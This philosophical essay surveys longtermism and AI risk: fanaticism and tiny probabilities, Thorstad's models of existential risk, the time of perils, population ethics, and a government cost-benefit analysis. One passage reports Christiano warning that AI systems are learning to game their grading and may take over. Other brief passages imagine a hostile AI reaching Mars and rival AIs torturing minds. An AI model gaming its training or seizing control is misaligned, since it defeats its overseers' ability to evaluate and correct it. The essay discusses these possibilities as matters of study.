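Another way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended it in 2019 under the name "Nicolausian discounting". According to Wilkinson, Monton's main argument is that you only live once. Maximizing expected value works well over a long series of bets, but nobody lives long enough to expect a win at odds of one in 10²⁰. Wilkinson replies that this argument works better for decisions about one's own life than for moral ones, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of many people, and some of their unlikely bets will succeed. But if eight billion people each took one bet at those odds, the chance that any of them would win would be less than one in ten billion.

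The rule of ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold is hard to state. Ten years of happy life can go in countless slightly different ways, each with a minute probability, so ignoring every outcome below the threshold may mean ignoring the ten years. Beckstead and Thomas revise the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at either end, except to break ties. This avoids the problem, but it makes the exact threshold very important. If the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold, the revised rule treats it as no better than a very slightly higher chance of creating one.

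The rule also doesn't exclude all long shots. If the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize still outweighs any sure good. Lowering the threshold allows worse gambles, but raising it means ignoring risks that sensible people insure against.

### Uncertainty about everything else

Wilkinson's argument builds on Christian Tarsney's work on uncertainty about distant worlds, but Tarsney draws a different conclusion from that work. As Russell explains, Tarsney proposes that stochastic dominance may be the only rule for choosing under risk. Under this rule, we must prefer an option that has a better chance of reaching every level of value, and if neither option does, we may choose either.

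How much the rule requires then depends on how uncertain we are about the rest of the universe. The number of inhabited planets could be tiny or enormous, so we are very uncertain about the total value of the world. Wilkinson reports Tarsney's conclusion that this uncertainty makes many long shots better than a modest sure thing, even at odds of one in a billion and probably at much lower odds. But at the mugger's odds, the rule may allow us to refuse.

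This compromise is attractive because the line between required and optional gambles comes from evidence about the universe, not an arbitrary threshold. But it implies that someone who pays the mugger may be making no mistake either. It also makes a great many options incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, so the rule often doesn't determine which to choose.

Beckstead and Thomas show that being unsure which of these views is right may not lead to moderate action. If we also handle moral uncertainty by expected value, and give any weight to a theory on which value has no limit, a large enough prize will always make that theory decisive. Even someone 99.9% confident that value has a ceiling would then have to act like a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas mention that one can avoid this by acting on whichever theory one finds most likely, but then theories one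 thinks almost as likely count for nothing.

### Whether AI risk is a tiny probability

Many people who work on AI risk think they don't need to settle any of this, because the chance of an AI catastrophe is not tiny. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%. Ord estimated in 2020 that AI had a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record of predictions on other subjects) gave it 0.38%.

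*'Sock puppets'*, a November 2026 Forbes Australia report on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, quotes a much more urgent warning from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback. He told the audience that he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading.

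These numbers are all estimates, and the experts' may be too high because people who expect a disaster are more likely than others to spend their careers studying it. But even the superforecasters' 0.38% is nearly four times the figure Greaves and MacAskill assume. With eight billion people alive, it comes to about 30 million expected deaths. One can think a risk of this size deserves serious attention without being a fanatic or counting future people.

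Critics answer that a donor's decision should depend on how much the donation lowers the risk, since no donor can eliminate a 5% risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, a $10,000 donation has about a one in ten billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. The same sum spent on bednets saves two or three people. A researcher who spends a whole career on the problem may have a much better chance of preventing a catastrophe, but that chance is still far smaller than 5%.

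Small chances of making a difference are common, however. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, compares longtermist projects with wearing a seat belt, voting and building safer nuclear reactors, and argues that it is hard to find a rule that rejects longtermist projects but allows the others. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a seat belt halves the risk of death, wearing one on a ten-mile trip saves a life about once in 20 million trips. Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated that one vote had on average about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election. If the better candidate would have made 300 million people better off by $200 each, a vote was still worth an expected $1,000 to the country.

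Ordinary safety work follows the same logic. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls an argument from around 2000 about whether a particle collider might set off a reaction that destroyed the Earth. Physicists had offered an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵ on the probability, which they considered reassuring. Kent pointed out that this bound allowed for about 100,000 expected deaths among people then alive, and about 10¹³ counting future generations. Even the smaller number was a good reason to want a better bound.

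### When the reply succeeds

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, explains that these cases involve a small change to a middling probability. A voter's candidate has, say, about a 50% chance of winning either way, and the vote raises it very slightly, rather than turning certain defeat into a tiny chance of victory. Similarly, humanity's chance of surviving AI is neither near zero without a donor's help nor near one with it. Tarsney thinks we should care about how well things turn out, not about whether we made the difference.

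The distinction matters for anyone who ignores small probabilities. Suppose the threshold is one in 100,000. If it applies to the probability of an outcome, we can ignore the mugger's story. A 5% chance of an AI catastrophe is far above the threshold, so lowering that chance to 4.99999999% counts in full. But if the threshold applies to the probability that one person makes a difference, neither the $10,000 donation nor a vote counts. According to an online summary, Petra Kosonen's working paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* argues that such thresholds threaten longtermism less than one might expect, even though they protect us from Pascal's mugging. One reason to doubt applying the threshold to one person's difference is that a million donors could each ignore their own contribution and together leave in place a risk they all find unacceptable.

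The difference one person makes can also be hard to determine. Tarsney notes that if history is very sensitive to small events, every choice may have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. The donor's 10⁻¹⁰ would then be the small difference between those two probabilities.

Tarsney doesn't think the distinction removes the discomfort. Raising the chance of a prize of 1,000,000 from 49.9999% to 50.0001% is worth an expected 2, so by expected value it is better than a sure gain of 1. He suspects that anyone who dislikes betting on a 0.0002% chance will dislike this bet too, although none of its outcomes is improbable. He argues that a general ban on such bets conflicts with very plausible principles, including that preferences should not be circular. He concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should claim only that it is optional.

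The comparison with voting is strongest when many people's efforts add up to something substantial. If returns stayed constant, a hundred grants of $1 billion would remove all of the 0.1% risk that Greaves and MacAskill assume. A donor who contributes a small part of that money, like a voter, joins a project with a real chance of success. By contrast, a million projects that each lower the risk by 10⁻²⁰ lower it by only 10⁻¹⁴ in total. Kokotajlo therefore warns longtermists against saying that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

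Unlike a vote, which officials add to a candidate's total, safety research is not certain to help. A technique might fail, or it might help a company sell a more dangerous system. The comparison with voting shows that a small effect can be worth having, but it gives no evidence that a particular grant has such an effect.

Kent's essay shows how easily less certain projects can claim the same support. He thinks there is about a 1% chance that physics beyond quantum theory will transform computing and AI in the medium term, and he wants people to make such a discovery before AI systems do. He writes that the research would be worth funding even if his probabilities were a thousand times too high, unless we must scale down the benefits to avoid Pascal's mugging. He sensibly says that proposals like his own should have a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a survey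 of rival projects that score as well. Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰ fails the first requirement, because he chose the number to show how large the future is, not because any project is known to achieve it.

The argument can depend on a tiny probability even when the risk of catastrophe is high, because a very large future may itself be very unlikely. Someone may think that AI has a 10% chance of ending civilization and that, if it doesn't, a future with 10⁵⁸ lives has only a 10⁻²⁸ chance of happening. That future would still contribute 10³⁰ expected lives, far more than any likelier future. A donor who prioritizes AI for that reason is relying on a tiny probability. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a donor doesn't need to, because AI safety does more good than bednets once the expected number of future people reaches 25 billion, about three times the number alive today.

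## Reasons the expected value may be far smaller than the headline numbers

Someone can accept that future lives count, that their value adds up (the total view) and that we should act on expected value, and still think the published estimates are much too high. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued this in the most detail. He grants those premises but disputes the estimates of how long humanity will last, how many people will live and how much anyone can change the odds.

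### If the risk never falls

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses a simple model, devised by Ord, to show that a higher existential risk often does not make it more important to act. Many people who want to reduce existential risk also think it is high. Ord himself puts the total for this century at one in six.

In the model, each century that humanity survives has the same value v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

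v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the expected value of the future is 0.8v ÷ 0.2 = 4v. This is only as much as four centuries like this one, even though the future could last for billions of years, because humanity would almost certainly survive for only a small fraction of that time.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks unchanged.

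1. If humanity survives this century, it gains v and then faces the same prospects as today. That is worth v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r, or 5v when r is 20%.
2. The cut raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r.
3. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv.

Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%, which is worth 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. Even removing the risk completely is worth only v, the value of one extra century. The risk level cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk. If we count in percentage points instead, a reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth 0.05v when r is 20% and 0.5v when r is 2%.

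This makes the expected value much smaller, but it doesn't necessarily defeat the case for AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill assume that spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk by 10⁻⁵. With ten billion people in each century and a constant risk of 20% per century, that saves 10⁻⁵ × 5 × 10¹⁰ = 500,000 lives in expectation. This is twice the 250,000 lives saved by spending the same money on bednets, whereas with 10¹⁴ future people it would be 4,000 times as many.

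One might object that later centuries will be more valuable than ours. A civilization that spread through space at a steady speed would fill a volume that grew with the cube of time, and its value might grow at the same rate. Thorstad calculates what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth under several kinds of growth:

| Growth in the value of a century | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
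| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth matters most when the risk is low, so it adds little value if we are pessimistic about risk. Under the same pessimism, cutting the risk in every future century doesn't add much either. If the risk per century is r = 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries.

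### The time of perils

The pessimist's best way out is the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, counting this one, and then falls to a much lower level, s, for good. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The part before the plus sign cannot exceed v. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. With r at 20%, two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1% per century, a 10% cut is worth 16v. (The paper's text gives 160 centuries, but its table and formula give 16.) If the later risk is one in a million per century, the same cut is worth 16,000v, and far more if the safe civilization spreads to other stars.

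However, the perilous period has to be short. If it lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth less than half a century even with a later risk of one in a million. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

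One proposed reason for the risk to fall so far and so soon is that humanity will mature. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who coined the phrase "time of perils", thought that humanity had become powerful without becoming wise. Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most twenty. That might make safety twenty times as important to them, but he thinks the risk has to fall by much more. Twenty is only a rough bound on the reduction in risk, since a government that cared twenty times as much might remove a danger completely.

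Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but points out that in the model the danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids could steer one towards the Earth. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the expense to others.

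Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only one in ten thousand per century. A hostile AI that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars as well. Colonies many light-years apart would be safer, but they probably won't exist for thousands of years.

The disagreement depends partly on where risk comes from. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, contrasts two possibilities. If a few causes, such as great-power wars and pandemics, produce most of the risk, then a civilization that has survived for a thousand centuries has almost certainly dealt with them, and its risk must have fallen. If instead people never run out of new technologies to invent, any new one could be fatal, however many they have survived. Even a one-in-a-million risk per century would leave about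 one chance in 22,000 of lasting a billion years.

People might eventually run out of dangerous technologies to invent. But if they first had to survive 500 of them, each with an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, they would have less than a 1% chance of getting through.

### Whether aligned AI would end the perils

Supporters of the cosmic-stakes argument have a more specific reason to expect the risk to fall. Aligned AI could monitor dangerous weapons, develop defences faster than attackers developed threats, and keep doing so for as long as copies of it ran. The perilous period would then end when such AI arrived. By Ord's estimates, AI accounts for more than half of this century's risk, so surviving its arrival would remove the largest danger and provide a way to control the others. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but sets it aside because it raises too many questions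 about AI to settle in one paper.

The argument requires AI powerful enough to control every other threat and reliable enough to be trusted with that power. If several rival groups had such systems, the groups might fight, and faster research might take more technologies out of Sittler's urn before anyone was ready for them. An authority strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also make its own bad values permanent.

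Yet people who fear an AI takeover have more reason than other pessimists to believe that we live in a time of perils that will end. They already believe that AI could control the world for an extremely long time, and a system that could do this for bad ends could probably do it for good ones. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be so powerful has less reason to expect it to end the perils, but also less reason to fear a takeover.

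A supporter doesn't have to be confident in the hypothesis, either. A 1% chance of two perilous centuries followed by a one-in-a-million risk makes a 10% cut worth about 160v, compared with 0.1v if the risk never falls. Under Thorstad's model, then, the expected value is small only if one is nearly certain that the risk will stay high. But most of that value comes from the possibility of lasting safety, so a reader who finds the arguments for it weak should lower the estimate accordingly.

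### Three disputed inputs

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies similar reasoning to published estimates, including Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad objects that Bostrom uses cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the next billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving those ten million centuries, risk must average no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). That is roughly a hundred thousand times below the usual estimates for this century. Thorstad's blog series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* calls Bostrom's claim "badly misleading" for this reason.

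Thorstad is right that Bostrom's figure depends on an unstated assumption that risk will be low in later centuries. But the action we take now doesn't have to cause that low risk. If humanity would have a 1% chance of lasting a billion years after surviving this century, cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would save an expected million lives. Bostrom's figure would then be a hundred times too high, and the disagreement is again about whether the future will be safe.

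Thorstad also criticizes estimates that ignore background risk, meaning the danger from everything except the threat in question. His example is a widely cited estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that cuts the risk from biological catastrophes by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise live on for a million years with a population of ten billion. Thorstad recalculated the cost of each year of life saved with a total existential risk of 20% per century:

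| Assumed biological catastrophes per century | Original estimate | With background risk | With background risk, if the programme helps only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

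The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so under the last column's assumptions they are more cost-effective than biosecurity in every case. The correction is smaller for AI if most of the total risk comes from AI, because removing AI risk would then leave much less danger.

Background risk also reduces the estimates for space. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10³⁶ lives in the Milky Way falls to 4 × 10²⁵ if the risk is 20% per century. Even that is too high, because the calculation assumes that people fill the galaxy immediately. Crossing the galaxy at 10% of the speed of light would take about a million years, and at a 20% risk per century the chance of surviving even a tenth of that time is about 10⁻⁹⁷.

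Thorstad thinks the remaining mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space they have. Global fertility has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and in most rich countries it has been well below two for decades. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if global fertility settles at 1.66, only about 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. That range includes the 25 billion at which AI safety and bednets do equal good on Greaves and MacAskill's figures. If so few people will be born, raising the birth rate could do more good on the total view than preventing extinction.

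Some expect groups with high birth rates to become a larger share of the population and reverse the decline. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children often don't keep their parents' attitudes to family size. That answer is reasonable for the next few centuries, but it is hard to know what people will want in ten thousand years.

Digital minds weaken the objection much more. They could copy themselves without raising children, and Thorstad grants that a digital population designed to expand might fill much of the available space. The objection therefore lowers the estimates for biological humans far more than it lowers Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸.

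### How long the effects of present acts last

Thorstad's models leave out another way that preventing extinction can lose its effect. If another intelligent species would have evolved on Earth in ten million years had humans died out, preventing our extinction now makes much less difference after that. Tarsney includes this possibility in a model that compares two uses of $1 million. Public health programmes would provide 10,000 years of healthy life, and research on preventing extinction would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

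Later events can cancel the effect of the research in two ways. A catastrophe may destroy the civilization that the research saved, or a new civilization may arise where there would otherwise have been none. Tarsney combines these into a yearly rate r, so the chance that the research still makes a difference after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ. He then multiplies this chance by the value of civilization at each moment and adds up the results.

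He deliberately chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. He supposed that a thousand years of work on survival by all of humanity would raise the chance of success by only one percentage point. One million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 million of AI safety spending lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10⁻⁸, or 500,000 times as much.

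If humanity starts settling the stars in a thousand years and expands at a tenth of the speed of light, preventing extinction does more good than public health whenever r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% per century. Below that point the advantage grows quickly:

| Yearly chance that the effect ends | Value of preventing extinction, relative to public health |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 |
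| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.5 billion |

In the middle of this range, an effect that lasts ten times as long is worth about 10,000 times as much, because by then civilization also occupies a volume a thousand times as large.

Thorstad thinks that settlers would spend about a thousand years developing each new planet before moving on. That would slow expansion to half a percent of the speed of light and lower the break-even risk to about 0.15% per century. If humanity never leaves the solar system, Tarsney's threshold falls to 1.2 in a hundred million per year, a level of risk that seems very hard to achieve. But this result depends heavily on his low estimate of how far spending can raise the chance of survival. If $1 million raised that chance by 10⁻¹⁰ and the solar system eventually held a hundred times as much value as today, research would have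 the higher expected value even if r were as high as 0.6% a year.

Nobody knows r, and one shouldn't just pick a likely value. If we assume that humanity settles the stars, even a one-in-a-billion chance that r is as low as one in ten million a year gives the research enough expected value to be the better choice. In a talk on the paper, Tarsney concludes that longtermism mostly survives the challenge, but that its advantage may come largely from tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, which brings back the problem of fanaticism. He also finds weak support for the view that longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions. If r is one in 100,000 a year, for example, 99% of the value arrives within about a million years.

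### Not knowing whether the future is good

All these models assume that a longer future is better. *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025) questions this. The future may contain a great deal of suffering, including among animals and other beings that most estimates leave out. People's lives have improved in many ways, but trends seldom last for millennia. Kruus cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the accuracy of expert political forecasts declined towards chance within about five years.

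Kruus also uses the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that the course of history depends on what people will discover, and that nobody can predict a discovery in detail without already having made it. This rules out detailed forecasts, but we can still predict some things without knowing future science. For example, beings who feel pain will usually try to avoid it.

In Kruus's strong form of cluelessness, we have no more reason to expect a good future than a bad one, so the two possibilities cancel out and preventing extinction does less good than some global health charities. But they have to cancel almost exactly. Suppose 10¹⁴ people will live, and either all of them will have good lives or all will have equally bad ones. If the chance of the good outcome is q, the expected value is (2q − 1) × 10¹⁴ good lives. Bednets do equally well at 25 billion good lives, and the expected value falls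 below that only if q is below 50.0125%. Anyone who thinks q is even slightly higher should still favour preventing extinction, and anyone who thinks it is slightly below 50% should consider extinction a benefit.

Critics can fairly respond that no one has evidence for such a precise number. If every value of q from 40% to 60% seems reasonable, the expected value could be hugely positive or hugely negative, and choosing 51% would be arbitrary. Philosophers disagree about what someone in this position should do. The problem is less serious for work that would make a surviving civilization kinder or wiser, because one can think such changes would improve the future without knowing whether it will be good on balance.

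Thorstad also argues that if careful writers made the three mistakes he identifies, each of which can change an estimate by several powers of ten, they have probably overlooked other factors too, and nobody knows whether those would raise or lower the result.

### Discounts for surprising claims

In 2011 GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky argued that donors should not take expected value estimates literally, even when they are unbiased. A donor starts with some idea of how much good charities usually do. A rough estimate is weak evidence, so it should change that idea only a little.

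In the simplest version, the prior and the estimate's error both follow a normal distribution. Suppose charities do 0 units of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates that a project does X units, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. Weighting the prior and the estimate by their reliability gives an adjusted value of X ÷ (1 + X²). This is highest, at 0.5, when the estimate is 1, and it falls as the estimate grows beyond that. An estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of a trillion becomes about a trillionth.

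This result depends on the bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible from the start. Real health programmes vary in effectiveness by factors of hundreds or more, so applying the same method to powers of ten is more realistic. Suppose a typical project is within about one power of ten of the average, and AI safety is estimated to be 10¹² times as good as average. If the estimate has a typical error of three powers of ten, the adjusted figure is about 16 times the average. With an error of six powers of ten, it is about twice the average. Both figures are far below a trillion, but AI safety still looks better than an ordinary charity. Karnofsky himself later funded it at Open Philanthropy.

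In 2007, Robin Hanson proposed an answer to Pascal's mugging that also applies here. If a world contains an enormous number of people, very few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the rest. The more people your choice would supposedly affect, the less likely it is that you are really in that position. This argument applies even if defenders are right that ordinary charities are the wrong comparison because none of them tries to affect the whole future.

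This almost exactly offsets the large numbers when applied to the cosmic endowment. If 10⁵⁸ people will ever live and the eight billion alive today decide whether the others exist, the chance that a randomly chosen person is one of the deciders is about 10⁻⁴⁸. Multiplying that chance by 10⁵⁸ lives gives about eight billion lives.

The usual reply is that we have evidence about our position, so we should not reason as if we were randomly chosen people. We can see that we live on a single planet, early in the history of technology, under a sky that looks empty. Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that a penalty this large could make someone keep disbelieving the mugger even after he tore open the sky to prove his powers. Hanson's argument is still a good reason to be suspicious of claims that your donation will decide the fate of galaxies, but it is a less convincing reason to ignore evidence from astronomy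 and history about our place in time.

### Doomsday, simulations and larger universes

The doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed, uses similar reasoning to predict that humanity will end fairly soon. About 10¹¹ people have been born so far. Suppose you initially think it equally likely that 2 × 10¹¹ or 10¹⁶ people will ever live. If you are a random member of everyone who will ever live, your chance of being among the first 10¹¹ is one half in the small case and one in 100,000 in the large case. Your early place therefore makes the small total 50,000 times as likely as the large one.

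The expected number of people falls from about 5 × 10¹⁵ to about 4 × 10¹¹. Replacing 10¹⁶ with 10⁵⁸ would still give about 4 × 10¹¹, because the probability of a future falls as fast as its size grows.

Many philosophers reject the doomsday argument. One response is that you were more likely to exist if more people were going to live, which exactly cancels the shift towards a small total. Bostrom has pointed out that this response, strangely, would settle some questions in astronomy without any observations. If two theories of the universe fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers, a philosopher who reasons this way would be almost certain that the theory with more observers is true. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution, so it would be rash either to rely on the doomsday argument or to give it no weight.

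The possibility that we live in a simulation is another reason to doubt the large estimates. A civilization with enough computers to run 10⁵⁸ digital lives could use a few of those computers to simulate its own past. Most people who seem to live in the early twenty-first century might then be inside simulations, many of which would end long before anyone settled the stars. The essayist Brian Tomasik argued in 2016 that this reduces the advantage of longtermist work over short-term help, because when you help somebody nearby, all your simulated copies help somebody too.

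Suppose one in a billion of those 10⁵⁸ lives is a simulated life from our time, enough for about 10³⁹ copies of a world of ten billion people. Spending $1 billion on bednets would save 250,000 people in each copy, or 2.5 × 10⁴⁴ in total, while a 10⁻⁵ cut in the risk to the real future would save 10⁵³ lives. AI safety would still do 400 million times as much good, but without the simulations it would do 4 × 10⁴⁷ times as much. A larger future would hold proportionally more copies, so its size doesn't affect the comparison. The result depends on the share of lives that are simulations of our time, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

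The computer scientist Wei Dai suggests in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) that the possibility of simulation could raise the stakes instead of lowering them. If computers in much larger universes are simulating ours, our descendants might be able to influence those universes. They might find a flaw in the software, or the simulators might let them out from kindness or for company. So much more value could be at stake there than in our universe that the cosmic endowment would be a small part of what matters.

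Dai also suggests that people who care about astronomical waste might already have reason to care less about waste in our universe. Before anyone knew how much computing our universe could support, a bargain among a person's values could have given the desire for as many good lives as possible less influence if the universe turned out to be small, in return for more if it turned out to be vast. Our universe seems to be on the small side, since it can support only a finite amount of computing. It might therefore be rational to act as if that bargain had been made, though Dai allows that a total utilitarian may not accept this.

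Dai isn't sure whether hoping to influence larger universes is a form of Pascal's mugging, and doesn't propose that anyone try it now. A philosophical mistake could waste more than the whole cosmic endowment, and no experiment would reveal it. Dai therefore wants AI systems that are good at philosophy as well as aligned with human values, so they can correct their users' philosophical errors before anyone acts on them.

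## Whether the argument needs people who do not yet exist

Nearly all the value in the cosmic-stakes argument belongs to people who will never exist if humanity dies out. If failing to create them is no loss, the stakes shrink from 10¹⁴ or 10⁵⁸ lives to about eight billion. That is still a great deal to lose, but the advice about AI may change, because the people alive today will otherwise die within decades, and advanced AI might save them.

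### Whether a happy life that never begins is a loss

On the total view, if a good life never comes to exist, the loss equals the well-being that life would have contained. This view implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose an excellent life has a well-being of 100 and a life barely worth living has a well-being of 1. Ten billion excellent lives add up to 10¹², and two trillion lives barely worth living add up to twice as much, so on the total view the second population is better.

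People who reject the total view also have trouble avoiding this conclusion. One version of Parfit's argument starts with ten billion people at welfare level 100. We then raise all of them to 101 and add ten billion others at 1. This does not seem to make things worse, since the original people are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living. Next we put all twenty billion at 52, which is more equal and raises both the total and the average. So twenty billion people at 52 seem better than ten billion at 100. If we repeat these steps, the population keeps doubling while its quality of life falls, until an enormous number of people have lives barely worth living.

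Some philosophers block the argument with a "critical level", which means that a new life adds value only to the extent that its well-being exceeds some level c. N people with a well-being of w then add N × (w − c). If c is 10, 10¹⁶ people at 5 make the world much worse, even though each of them is glad to be alive. A vast future could therefore be very good or very bad, depending on whether its average well-being is above c.

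Many people feel that adding a happy person is neither good nor bad. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour "making people happy" but are "neutral about making happy people". John Broome pointed out a difficulty. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child whose well-being is 50, or the same child at 80. If neutral means "equally good", having no child is as good as having the child at 50 and as good as having the child at 80. Having the child at 50 must then be as good as having the child at 80, but it is worse. One can answer that adding the child makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. But then a policy that harms people alive now and also leads to more births may be no worse than doing nothing, as though the births had cancelled the harm.

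The non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous, is another difficulty for person-affecting views. A child conceived a month later would be a different child. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two they change who exists. Suppose our choices about AI make us richer but leave people in 2300 with narrow, poor lives that are still worth living. Those people would never have been born if we had chosen better, so we have not made anyone in 2300 worse off. On a strict person-affecting view, we have done nothing wrong to them, which is hard to believe.

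Person-affecting views are often repaired by adding that if somebody will exist either way, it is better that the happier person does. Greaves and MacAskill claim that work on AI is worthwhile on most person-affecting views. Their claim depends on something like this repair, because different people would live under a badly built AI than under a good one. Thornley objects that the repair fails when the choice comes in two stages. Someone could first create a person with a poor but worthwhile life, and later decline to create a different person with a wonderful one. Each choice seems permissible by itself, yet together they produce the result that the repaired view forbids. Even if the repair works, it gives us no reason to prevent extinction for the sake of people who would otherwise never be born.

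### When suffering counts for more

Most people think that it would be wrong to create a child who would live in agony, but that nobody has a duty to create a happy one. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. One explanation is that the miserable child would have a complaint against us, whereas if we don't create the happy child, nobody exists to complain.

If wellbeing is added up across people, the asymmetry can turn the cosmic-stakes argument into an argument against creating a large future. Suppose that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth and that one in a million would be miserable. Ten billion people would then be miserable, which is more than the number alive today. If their misery counts against creating this future and the happiness of the others counts for nothing, the future is worse than an empty Earth. A defender of the asymmetry can let the happiness of some people offset the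 misery of others without treating it as a reason to create anyone, but then a good future is no better than an empty Earth, though no worse either.

Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that some longtermists give more weight to preventing future suffering than to making sure that future generations exist. If a unit of suffering counts k times as much as a unit of happiness, a future is good only if it contains more than k times as much happiness as suffering. If the ratio of happiness to suffering is 100 to 1 and k is 1,000, each additional galaxy that people settle in this way makes things worse, and the size of the cosmic endowment becomes a reason to fear expansion. Settlers might bring wild animals to other planets or put digital minds to work without caring whether they suffer. Rival AI systems might torture minds to carry out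 threats against each other. In a future with 10⁵⁸ lives, one life of torture per billion would mean 10⁴⁹ such lives. Nobody knows how likely these outcomes are, or how likely 10⁵⁸ happy lives are.

People who hold such views need not welcome an AI catastrophe, because an AI that killed everyone might then settle the galaxies itself, with no concern for the minds it created. They still have reason to work on AI, though mainly on preventing the worst outcomes, for instance by protecting digital minds. If Pearce's plan to replace pain with degrees of happiness worked everywhere and lasted, it would also answer their objection to a large population.

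### Prevention for people alive today

Governments can justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes without taking a position on any of this. Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. The calculation runs as follows:

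1. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together they give at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, or 1.85% per decade. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
2. A programme of prevention would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
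3. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people. With 330 million Americans, the programme saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. The Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life is $7 million, which makes these lives worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, a discount rate of 7% reduces it to $646 billion.
6. About 80% of the years of life saved go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

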